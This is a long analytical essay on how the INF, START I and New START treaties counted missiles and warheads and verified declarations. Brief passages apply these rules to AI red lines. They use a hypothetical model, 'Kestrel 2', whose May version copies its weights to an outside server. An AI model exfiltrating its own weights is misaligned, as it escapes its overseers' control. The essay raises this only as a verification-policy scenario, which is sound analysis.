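The fullest public account of the evidence is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2018. Coats said Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances "well over" 500 kilometers, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometers. He thought Russia had probably counted on the other cruise missiles it was legally developing at the same site to provide cover for the violation.

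Each set of flights could appear legal on its own. The treaty allowed the long flights if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft, and the short ones if the missile could not fly 500 kilometers. Coats said that "by putting the two types of tests together", Russia had developed a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

The argument under Article VII began with the long flights, which showed the missile's range, because a cruise missile that has flown well over 500 kilometers must have enough fuel to do so. The mobile launcher showed that Russia meant to base the missile on the ground, so the long flights lost their exemption. One 9M729 was therefore a ground-launched missile of prohibited range, which meant that every 9M729 counted as one. The State Department concluded in its 2015 and 2016 compliance reports that "all missiles of that type" were prohibited, along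 with all launchers of the type used to fire them.

The whole U.S. accusation depended on showing that the missile on the fixed launcher and the missile on the mobile launcher were the same type. Because of the type rule, the United States did not have to show that any missile in a Russian battalion had ever flown 500 kilometers, or that anyone had fired a 9M729 that far from a mobile launcher.

### Russia's answer

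For several years Russia denied any violation and complained that the United States would not provide details. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's Russian designation in November 2017. A year later Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile short-range system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometers when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017.

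On January 23, 2019, the Russian military showed the 9M729's launch canister and launcher to foreign attachés and journalists at a park outside Moscow. American and NATO officials stayed away, and said that seeing the canister would not establish the missile's range. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery troops, called the 9M729 a "modernized modification" of an older missile, the 9M728, and said the two shared most of their components, according to Interfax's *Missile 9M729 features more powerful warhead, higher precision*. He said the new missile was 53 centimeters longer to make room for a bigger warhead and a better guidance system. He also said that the engine and fuel tank were essentially unchanged, and that the extra weight cut the range from 490 to 480 kilometers.

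The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) noted that the briefing did not directly rebut the American account of the tests. Matveyevsky came close when he said that all the surface-to-surface missiles tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty limit, but it was not clear whether he was including naval missiles. Coats had already complained that Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher flights.

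Russia's defense that the missile was a modified 9M728 was risky, because if the two were one type and the Americans were right about the long flights, the 9M728 was also banned under Article VII. The United States did not make that claim. It told Russia that the offending missile was distinct from the R-500, another name for the 9M728.

It is hard to say who was right, because the treaty had no rule for deciding. Hoffmann notes that the 9M728 looks much like an export missile that is 6.2 meters long. If the 9M728 is the same length, an extra 53 centimeters is an increase of about 8.5 percent, which would have made the longer missile a new type under SALT II's five percent rule for intercontinental missiles.

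The launcher raised a similar question. According to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*, Matveyevsky said that Russia had developed a special version of the launcher for the 9M729. It held four missiles, while the earlier version held two 9M728s. If both versions had counted as one type, a single 9M729 launch would have brought the older launchers under the ban too.

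### What outsiders could check

Very little of the American evidence was public while the treaty was in force. Arms Control Today's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists* pointed out that the State Department's 2016 report, like the two before it, did not identify the missile or give the number or location of the tests. American officials said they had given Russia much more in private, including test coordinates, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the launcher's chassis. Coats gave his account about six weeks after Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and he still released no flight data.

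The United States had reason to withhold information, because publishing a missile's track would reveal what American sensors could follow. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more details to find out how the United States had detected the violation.

Hoffmann has tried to estimate the missile's range without secret data. Using dimensions from a graphic by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he calculates that the missile can hold about 433 liters of fuel, weighing some 407 kilograms. He assumes that it has the same engine as the related Kalibr missiles and cruises at 800 kilometers an hour, burning about 188 kilograms of fuel an hour. The fuel would then last roughly 2.16 hours, enough to fly 1,728 kilometers.

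Hoffmann's figure depends on how much of the body is fuel tank, and Russia's cutaway diagram differed on that point. But the margin is large. At the same rate of consumption, a missile that ran out of fuel after 500 kilometers would need only about 118 kilograms of it, less than 30 percent of his estimate. He considers a tank that small implausible in a missile of this size. The calculation is good evidence about range as the treaty defined it for cruise missiles, but it cannot confirm or refute what Coats said about the test flights.

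### Why no procedure settled the dispute

The treaty had the most intrusive inspections the two countries had ever accepted. Inspectors could visit missile bases, storage sites and repair facilities at short notice, and they kept a permanent watch outside one assembly plant in each country. These rights expired on May 31, 2001, about seven years before the first 9M729 test. They would not have helped much with a disputed flight test anyway, because examining a missile in storage does not show where another one landed in an earlier test.

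Complaints went to the Special Verification Commission, which consisted of the treaty's parties and had no independent members who could rule against one of them. It met in November 2016, for the thirtieth time since the treaty took effect, and again in December 2017. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* reported that the State Department announced only that the 2016 session had taken place. Russia also made accusations, including that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

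The two governments made a last attempt in Geneva on January 15, 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the prohibited range, if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania could not be converted. The United States refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

The refusal is easier to understand given how little a demonstration could have proved. A short flight would have shown only that the missile flew a short distance that time, perhaps with a partly filled tank. Inspectors would have learned more if they could measure the tank and choose a missile at random from a working battalion, but the two sides never agreed to such an inspection. Both suspended their participation on February 2, 2019, and the treaty lapsed on August 2.

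### The missile's use in Ukraine

Better evidence about the missile's range emerged six years later. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country. A second Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August 2025 and two in 2022. One missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, near Lviv, on October 5, and a military source said it had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) cites Ukrainian prosecutors for the same distance.

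The 1,200-kilometer figure comes from one side in a war, but the village's location partly checks it. Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory, so a missile launched from Russia must have flown farther than the old limit to reach it. Reuters examined pictures of debris from the attack, and two of the fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, found that the parts matched what he would expect of the missile. Analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes later looked at ten images from several regions and thought it highly likely that they showed the 9M729, though Balmforth could not verify where or when the photographs were taken.

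Together with Hoffmann's calculation, this makes Russia's figure of 480 kilometers very hard to believe, at least for the missiles it fires now. It does not prove that the missiles of 2015 could fly as far, since Russia was free to modify the design after the treaty ended. It also adds nothing to what was known in 2019 about the fixed-launcher flights, which American intelligence reported and Russia denied.

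### Russia's argument about HIMARS launchers

Russia has since used the same type rule against the United States. On August 4, 2025, its Foreign Ministry announced the end of a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Vladimir Putin had declared the moratorium in 2019, but NATO governments had never believed it. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that one of the ministry's complaints concerned the Precision Strike Missile. The US Army fires this new ballistic missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that also fires short-range artillery rockets.

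The Army had designed the missile to fly at most 499 kilometers, one kilometer below the treaty's threshold. In October 2021, after the treaty had ended, the Army flew one beyond that range. The Russian ministry argued that under the treaty's rules, testing the missile from a HIMARS would have brought all HIMARS launchers under the ban.

This reading of Article VII is sound if the flight reached 500 kilometers. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the farthest it had flown in a test, and once a launcher had fired a prohibited missile, every launcher of its type counted as prohibited. SALT II's launcher rule worked the same way, but it let the owner keep the launchers if they fit under a ceiling. Under the INF Treaty, the United States would have had to destroy all its HIMARS trucks, including those that had fired only short-range rockets. The argument had no legal force in 2025,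 and Russia was by then producing missiles the treaty had banned, but it shows how much an owner who used one launcher for several jobs could lose from a single test.

The HIMARS case would also have been easy to decide, since nobody disputed which missile had flown or what had launched it. In the 9M729 dispute, the two governments disagreed about whether the long flights had happened and which missile had made them, and Article VII could not settle either question. A red line with a similar rule could specify that if the May version of Kestrel 2 copies its weights to an outside server, the January version is banned as well. The parties would still need a way to establish that the copying took place and an agreed test of whether the two versions belong to the same type.

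## How START I assigned warhead numbers to missile types

Under the INF Treaty, the parties had to decide only whether a missile was banned. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, which opened in Geneva in June 1982, the United States wanted to limit the total number of warheads, so it needed a warhead number for every missile. American negotiators already had a candidate from SALT II, which was the most re-entry vehicles that any missile of the type had carried in a test.

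A few days before the talks began, Lowenthal calculated what would happen if the parties applied that number strictly to the Minuteman III and two other missiles:

| Missile | Missiles deployed | Tested maximum per missile | Warheads reportedly aboard | Count at the tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (United States, on land) | 550 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (United States, on submarines) | 320 | 14 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
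| SS-18 (Soviet Union, on land) | 308 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The SS-18's 14 comes from reports about its release maneuvers. At the ten recorded in SALT II, the force would have counted as 3,080.

Reagan had proposed to limit each side to 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on land. The 1,650 warheads on the Minuteman IIIs would have fit under the land limit, but not if they were counted as 3,850. Under that count, the United States could have kept only 357 Minuteman IIIs, carrying 1,071 actual warheads, even if it had scrapped all its other land-based missiles.

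The rule would also have given the United States a reason to add warheads. If a missile counts as seven whether it carries three or seven, its owner may as well load seven, and 357 full missiles would carry 2,499 warheads. The United States could then have had fewer Minuteman IIIs but about 850 more warheads on them. Lowenthal pointed out this incentive and also worried that fewer launchers would give an attacker fewer targets and make a first strike more tempting.

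Submarines were harder to fit under a warhead limit than silo-based missiles. An Ohio-class submarine carried 24 missiles with eight warheads each, or 192 in all, and a navy could not reduce that number one missile at a time, as an air force could with silos.

### Negotiated numbers for existing missiles

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on July 31, 1991. The Soviet Union then broke up, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all ratified the treaty by the time it entered into force on December 5, 1994 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*). Each side had seven years to reduce its arsenal to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on missiles.

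For missiles already in service, the negotiators agreed on a number for each type instead of using the tested maximum. They settled almost all of these numbers at the Washington summit in December 1987, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which the State Department prepared for the Senate. Minuteman III counted as three warheads, although it had flown with seven. The SS-18 counted as ten, so the limit of 154 heavy missiles matched the limit of 1,540 warheads on them. Some of the older Soviet SS-11s carried three re-entry vehicles, but each missile counted as one warhead because it could not aim them separately.

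START I also barred both sides from building, testing or deploying a missile with more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to its type, and no missile could have more than ten. To count the Minuteman III as three, the United States therefore had to give up the right to fly it with seven again. Inspectors could look at the re-entry vehicles on some deployed missiles, which the State Department's *Letter of Submittal* (1991) called a "spot check". A low number would have been much riskier to accept without these inspections, which SALT II lacked.

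The warhead number attributed to a missile type could change after the owner modified the missile, as happened with the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile. In 1987 the two sides had agreed to count it as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990, Soviet representatives said they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms built to hold seven. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured Secretary of State James Baker in a letter that the new front ends could not carry more than three. The parties accepted three as the new number, but they counted the other four warheads on each missile toward the limit on how many warheads Moscow could remove from its count in this way.

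### The 40 percent floor for new missiles

Negotiators could not agree on numbers for missiles that did not exist yet, so they used test results. Each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested on that type, including simulated releases, as in SALT II.

This left unsolved Senator Glenn's problem of a large missile tested with only a few warheads. START I partly solved it by setting a minimum number based on the missile's payload. The parties took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, and rounded down. The attributed number was the larger of this result and the tested maximum.

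Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 3,950 kilograms, and the lightest re-entry vehicle its owner has tested on it weighs 200 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,580 kilograms, and 1,580 divided by 200 is 7.9. Rounded down, this means the missile counts as carrying at least seven warheads, even if it has never flown with more than four. If it has flown with nine, it counts as carrying nine.

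In modern missiles, re-entry vehicles make up about half of the throw-weight, and the bus, its fuel and the guidance equipment make up most of the rest. The Soviet Union nevertheless insisted on a figure of 40 percent, because some of its designs were less efficient and it did not want them counted as carrying more warheads than they could. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would count as carrying nine warheads instead of seven.

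An owner could still try to lower the minimum by understating the throw-weight, for example by flying the missile only with light payloads. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, the negotiators addressed this by requiring the recorded throw-weight of a new land-based missile to be at least what the missile could deliver to 11,000 kilometers with full fuel tanks. For a submarine missile, the distance was 9,500 kilometers. The owner used its own methods for the calculation, under assumptions the parties had agreed on.

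An owner could also have tested a missile with extra weight and dropped the weight just before the engine cut out so that it did not count as payload. The parties therefore counted almost everything that separated from the final stage once the missile was within 1,000 meters per second of its final speed. An owner who dropped the weight earlier would have learned little about carrying a heavier load to a useful range.

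Some rules protected a missile's owner from an overstated throw-weight. Soviet engineers often put extra measuring equipment on early test flights, which made the payload heavier than it would be in service. The parties agreed to disregard the first seven flights when determining throw-weight, unless one of them exceeded the later results by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

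The 40 percent rule did not automatically apply to a missile whose front section was of a fundamentally new design. The parties would have to decide in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, whether to apply it. Until they agreed, the missile would count as carrying the maximum number of warheads with which it had been tested. Each side could have only two such types, which limited how much it could gain from a long disagreement.

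The minimum did not remove the incentive in Lowenthal's table. If a country had tested a missile with four warheads but the missile counted as seven, three warheads it did not have counted against its limit, and the counting rule did not stop it from adding them.

### Downloading

Under START I, a country could also reduce the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile by removing some, which negotiators called downloading. This let it avoid scrapping good missiles or designing new ones that carried fewer warheads. In June, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Pentagon wanted to reduce Minuteman III from three warheads to one or two. But removed warheads can be put back, and the Bush administration was divided over the risk, with Baker and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, on opposite sides.

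In the oral history *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, a former chief American negotiator, complained that the Soviet Union wanted to count its rail-based SS-24 as five warheads instead of ten while keeping the extra weapons. In his view, Soviet negotiators were asking the United States to trust them about what a missile could carry. On July 11, less than three weeks before the signing, Baker still called downloading "a problem area", according to the Los Angeles Times.

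The final rules permitted downloading under conditions that made it harder to reverse. Suppose a country has 100 land-based missiles of an existing type, each counted as carrying ten warheads, and wants to lower that count.

START I let each side take credit for removing at most 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could claim these reductions on Minuteman III and up to two other missile types, and the Soviet Union could claim them on the SS-N-18 and up to two others. Reductions on those other types could not exceed 500 warheads. The cap limited how far a country could exceed the treaty's limits by putting the warheads back. A side at the limit of 4,900 missile warheads could have reached 6,150, about a quarter more.

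The country would then choose a new number, which could be no more than four below the number attributed when the treaty was signed. Its missiles could therefore count as six warheads each, but not five. At six, the 100 missiles would count as 400 fewer warheads. This condition limited the number of empty places on any one missile. Without it, a side could have used its whole allowance to have a few large missiles counted as carrying one warhead each, though each had room for nine more.

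The country could not keep missiles of the same type at one land base if they had different attributed numbers. If it downloaded only half of the 100, it would have to put them at a different base from the rest. Otherwise, if inspectors found ten warheads on a missile, the country could say it was one of those still allowed to have ten. Submarines move around, so the equivalent rule for their missiles applied to all the bases next to one ocean. The Soviet Union based all its SS-N-23 submarine missiles next to a single ocean, so it would have had to download all of them or none.

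Because the reduction is greater than two warheads per missile, the country must also destroy each missile's re-entry vehicle platform and replace it with a new one. For Minuteman III, START I required this for any reduction. A missile that kept its old platform would still have fittings for the missing warheads, so crews could reload it much faster.

The requirement to destroy the old platform was the weakest of the conditions. The negotiators never defined the platform or said which parts of it an owner had to destroy, so each country could decide for itself. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* acknowledges that there were no measures to verify the destruction. Inspectors could count the re-entry vehicles on a downloaded missile, but the treaty gave them no way to confirm that the old platform was gone.

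Under the last condition, once the country had reduced its missiles to six warheads each, it could not give any new type of land-based missile more than six. A similar rule applied to submarine missiles. A country therefore could not remove warheads from its old missiles to make room under the ceiling for a new one with ten. Reductions on Minuteman III or the SS-N-18, the missiles that the two sides most wanted to download, did not trigger these limits. New types could not be downloaded at all.

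The parties also ruled out lowering the attributed number for heavy missiles, which in practice meant the SS-18. The United States had entered the talks wanting to halve the number of these missiles, and attributing fewer warheads to each one would have left the missiles and their lifting capacity in place.

### The bomber discount

The parties deliberately attributed fewer weapons to bombers than the aircraft could carry. An American heavy bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though the treaty allowed it to carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8, though it was allowed up to 16. A heavy bomber armed only with nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried.

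The discount suited the American aim of reducing ballistic missiles first. A missile arrives within about half an hour and cannot be recalled, whereas a bomber takes hours and can turn back, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack. The United States also had more to gain from the discount because it relied more heavily on bombers than the Soviet Union did.

Soviet negotiators were concerned about how many cruise missiles the rule left out, and the two sides compromised by limiting the number of bombers that qualified. The United States could apply the discount to 150 bombers and the Soviet Union to 180. Any beyond that counted at the full number of cruise missiles they were equipped for. The maximum number of uncounted cruise missiles was therefore nearly the same on each side:

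| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers eligible for the discount | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads attributed to each | 10 | 8 |
| Most long-range cruise missiles allowed on each | 20 | 16 |
| Most that could go uncounted | 1,500 | 1,440 |

If the United States had kept 4,900 warheads on missiles and filled the rest of its 6,000-warhead limit with 110 bombers carrying cruise missiles, the bombers would have counted as 1,100 warheads but could have carried 2,200, for an actual total of 7,100. In START II, which never took effect, the two countries agreed to end what Air & Space Forces Magazine called the "deliberate undercounting" of bomber weapons.

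### A presumption with an exception

Under the bomber rule, a plane that carried long-range cruise missiles counted as eight or ten times as many warheads as one that did not, but an outsider could not always tell whether a plane carried them. Article III(9)(e) made the owner responsible for showing which bombers did not. According to the text reproduced by the United States Department of State, if one heavy bomber had such missiles, all bombers of its type counted as having them, "except those that are not so equipped and are distinguishable" from the rest.

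A B-52 counted as having cruise missiles unless it was not equipped with them and also looked different from the B-52s that were. A B-52 without cruise missiles therefore still counted as having them if it looked the same as one with them.

A force of 100 B-52s, 60 of them carrying long-range cruise missiles, would count as 640 warheads if the other 40 were distinguishable (60 × 10 plus 40 × 1) and as 1,000 if they were not. The owner could therefore lower its count by 360 warheads by making the difference visible, and it was also best placed to do so.

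START I's standard for distinguishing bombers was easier to meet than SALT II's "functionally related observable difference", which the other side had to be able to see with its own satellites. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, two bombers were distinguishable if their functional and external differences, taken together, were visible to national technical means or, if the inspecting side found that evidence inconclusive, during an inspection. The owner chose the features and demonstrated them at an exhibition, but there had to be a real functional difference, and the other side could take a complaint to the commission.

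Under Article III(9)(e), if nobody had flight-tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from any bomber of a type, no bomber of that type counted as having one. This rule covered the American B-2. It was not enough for the B-1, so the two sides exchanged letters with detailed provisions to give the Soviet Union confidence that the B-1 was not equipped for such missiles.

An owner could also divide a type into visibly different groups called *variants*. Some B-52Hs had places for 12 long-range cruise missiles and others for 20. Without separate variants, every B-52H beyond the 150 eligible for the discount would have counted as 20. The United States could have reduced the overcount by declaring two variants, but would then have had to show inspectors how to tell them apart.

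### Agreed numbers and disputed facts

In START I, "warhead" is a unit of account and never refers to a physical object. The treaty calls the object on the missile a re-entry vehicle. This distinction let the parties agree on a number even when they disagreed about the weapon or knew the number was wrong.

American negotiators believed that the Soviet SS-N-23 missile released its re-entry vehicles from its final stage instead of from a separate bus, and they had written a special method for measuring the throw-weight of missiles with that design. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union declared that neither the SS-N-23 nor any of its other missiles had that design. The United States accepted a throw-weight for the SS-N-23 calculated by the ordinary method, but reserved the right to contest the throw-weight of any later missile with a similar design.

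Both sides knew that some entries in the count were false. A deployed silo counted as containing a missile even when it was empty. If a country finished a silo for a new missile before the missile had flown, there were no tests on which to base an attributed warhead number. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the country had to declare that the silo held an existing type, then declare it converted to the new type once the new missile had been tested.

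The parties also had to negotiate when a modified missile counted as a new type and received a new warhead number instead of keeping its agreed one. This was the last major issue to be resolved. Soviet negotiators refused to accept throw-weight as one of the criteria. Rowny recalled that Bush and Gorbachev settled it over lunch after an economic summit in London in July 1991. A missile could qualify as a new type if its throw-weight rose by at least 21 percent and the length of its first stage changed by at least five percent. Other qualifying changes included a ten percent difference in launch weight or length, twice what SALT II had required.

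The attributed numbers applied until START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, counted the warheads actually aboard each missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains, but still attributed one warhead to each bomber.

The two sides in START I negotiated how many warheads to attribute to each missile type, and the numbers did not have to match what the missiles actually carried. Governments could use the same approach for AI. If the May version of Kestrel 2 crossed a red line, they could agree to treat the January version as if it had crossed the line too, without its developer conceding that it would. But the two sides in START I could tolerate inaccurate numbers because each had thousands of warheads to allocate and could trade an overcount in one place for an undercount in another. The developer of a banned model could not make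 such a trade.

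## Why New START counted the warheads on each missile instead

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the successor to START I, in April 2010. Under Article III, each missile counted as the number of re-entry vehicles actually on it, rather than the largest number of warheads tested on its type. If one missile carried a single re-entry vehicle and another of the same type carried three, the first counted as one warhead and the second as three. Only bombers kept an attributed number, which was one warhead each.

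New START took effect on February 5, 2011, and gave each side seven years to come down to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit of 800 covered all launchers and bombers, including those not deployed.

### What the new rule did to the totals

By the time START I expired, its count included many warheads that did not exist. The United States had rebuilt four missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but according to the Congressional Research Service, each still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. The four submarines added 768 warheads to the American total.

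The gap was wider still for missiles in service. Here is the missile force the United States planned to keep under New START, alongside the count that START I's original numbers would have given:

| Missile | Deployed | Warheads aboard | Count at START I's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 | 400 | 1,200 (three each) |
| Trident | 240 | 1,090 | 1,920 (eight each) |
| Total | 640 | 1,490 | 3,120 |

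With each of its 60 bombers counted as one warhead, this force came to exactly 1,550. Under START I's numbers, the missiles alone would have counted as twice the limit, and the United States would have had to scrap missiles or use START I's restrictive procedures to lower the number of warheads counted for each one. Under New START, it could remove warheads and keep the missiles. It also had no reason to fill every missile, because empty warhead places no longer counted toward the limit.

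But the same force had room for another 1,630 warheads. New START restricted downloading much less than START I had. Hans Kristensen, who tracked nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out in *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* that the treaty did not limit how many warheads either country could keep in storage to load back on. He had estimated in 2010 that Russia would have little room to add warheads, since its missiles were already loaded nearly to capacity. The treaty therefore depended on how likely each side was to catch the other putting warheads back.

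### How ten inspections a year could check the numbers

Satellites still could not see under a missile's nose cone. New START relied on declarations that inspectors could test.

Every six months, each side declared the total number of warheads on its deployed missiles. Each side also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and listed it in a shared database. START I had required unique identifiers only for mobile land-based missiles. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* allowed the owner to use its own marking technology but prohibited it from ever changing an identifier. The two sides notified each other when they moved missiles between facilities or took them out of their launchers. By late November 2019, they had exchanged 19,128 notifications.

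Each side could send inspectors at short notice to a base with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors chose a missile only after hearing these numbers, then read its identifier and counted its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts described something on the missile as a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that it was not nuclear.

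The hosts had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would open, so they could not correct a false count for that missile alone.

Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declares, and inspectors pick ten missiles a year independently and at random. The chance that all ten were declared correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year. If the cheating continues, that chance rises to about 88 percent by the end of a second year.

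This calculation assumes that every missile is equally likely to be picked. Real inspectors chose a base first, so a country could have put its extra warheads at the bases they visited least. The calculation also assumes that the country cannot remove the warheads between learning of the visit and handing over the list, that inspectors never miscount, and that all ten inspections go to missiles. At an air base, inspectors looked at up to three bombers instead. If three of the ten visits were to air bases, the chance of catching the cheating within a year would fall to 52 percent.

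How well these odds deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain. In a force of 640 missiles, putting two extra warheads on every tenth missile would add 128 warheads, about 8 percent of the treaty limit. Overloading one missile in a hundred would carry only about a 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, but it would add only about a dozen warheads. Overloading half the force would add 640, but ten random picks would almost certainly expose it. Inspectors could easily miss a small violation, but they had a good chance of catching one large enough to matter militarily.

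A random inspection also supports a different inference from a flight test. Inspectors used it to judge whether the owner's declarations were reliable, which took a series of visits. They could not infer from finding three warheads on one Minuteman III how many were on the next.

### Why each bomber still counted as one

Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that under the missile rule, every bomber would therefore have counted as zero. But the weapons were stored on or near the air bases, and crews could load them. The negotiators compromised on one warhead per bomber and justified the low number, as in START I, on the grounds that bombers are slow.

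The United States and Russia could have counted the bomber weapons in storage bunkers. According to American officials whom Kristensen cited in March 2010, the United States wanted actual weapon counts for bombers, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the bunkers. This fits the official explanation, since an inspector who could look only at the aircraft would have found no weapons to count.

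Kristensen called New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead a "fake" counting rule. A base with 22 B-52s would count as 22 warheads even if it stored hundreds of weapons. He estimated that applying the rule to the two countries' forces at the time would have left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads.

Attribution was a substitute for access, so the two governments dropped attributed numbers for missiles, which inspectors could open, and kept one for bombers, whose weapons inspectors could not see. Access alone was not enough, because START I's spot checks had confirmed only that a missile had no more than the number of warheads attributed to its type. New START added a declaration for each missile, which gave inspectors an exact number to check. It also helped that relations were better in 2010 and that the United States had 15 years of START I data on the Russian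 force.

Parties to an AI red line would face a similar choice. If inspectors could pick a deployment of Kestrel 2 at random and test it against what its developer had declared, the parties would have less reason to count the May version's behavior against the January version. If the developer or its government refused these tests, the parties would again have to infer one version's behavior from another's.

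### How bombers and launch tubes left the count

A country could remove a bomber from the count by cutting it up or converting it so that it could not use nuclear weapons. A converted bomber had to be distinguishable from the nuclear bombers of its type, by much the same standard as in START I. It also had to be based separately from those bombers unless the two sides agreed otherwise. They agreed on an exception for types that included both nuclear and converted bombers, and American negotiators told Russia that they planned to keep nuclear and converted B-52Hs at one base.

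New START also let a whole type of bomber leave the treaty. The B-1 no longer had a nuclear mission, but the United States had never converted it under START I's procedures, so each one still counted as a nuclear bomber. Under New START, a single unconverted B-1 was enough to keep the type in the treaty. The type dropped out once the United States had converted the last B-1 and shown Russia the feature that distinguished the converted planes, which removed 94 aircraft from the count.

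Submarines gained the most flexibility. Under START I, a navy had to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine to remove its launch tubes from the count. Under New START, the United States could disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines and keep sailing with the other 20. It also began converting B-52Hs in September 2015 and planned to finish 42 by early 2017.

On February 5, 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia said it could not confirm that these conversions permanently prevented the disabled tubes from launching Trident missiles or the converted B-52s from using nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that its procedures were sufficient.

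Under New START, a conversion had to make the missile tube or bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm the result. However, the owner could develop its own conversion procedure. The other side could ask for a demonstration and discuss the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, but it could not reject the procedure or delay its use. Russia could therefore say that it was not satisfied, while the United States could stop counting the converted tubes and bombers.

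The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most allowed, so whether it met the limit depended on who was right. Counting the 56 disabled tubes and 42 bombers would have put it 98 over, and the tubes alone could have held missiles with 448 warheads.

The negotiators had dealt better with the risk of reversal for the four submarines rebuilt to carry cruise missiles. After an initial exhibition, Russia could make up to six more inspections over the life of the treaty to confirm that the United States had not converted them back. A similar right to reinspect the disabled tubes might have reassured Russia more than a single demonstration, although it would not have satisfied a demand for permanence. In March 2019, Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States addressed the complaint. The two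 countries nevertheless extended it in February 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

### How the inspections and the treaty ended

Inspections continued through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and both sides usually used their full annual quota. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would stay within the limits but stopped supplying data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. For the treaty's last three years, neither government had a current list of the other's warheads or any way to check one.

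New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement, but Donald Trump turned him down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that included China. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", since such an agreement needs long, expert-level negotiation (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

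Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and announced no steps toward limiting their arsenals. China has little reason to accept a common ceiling. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement before the meeting omitted China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

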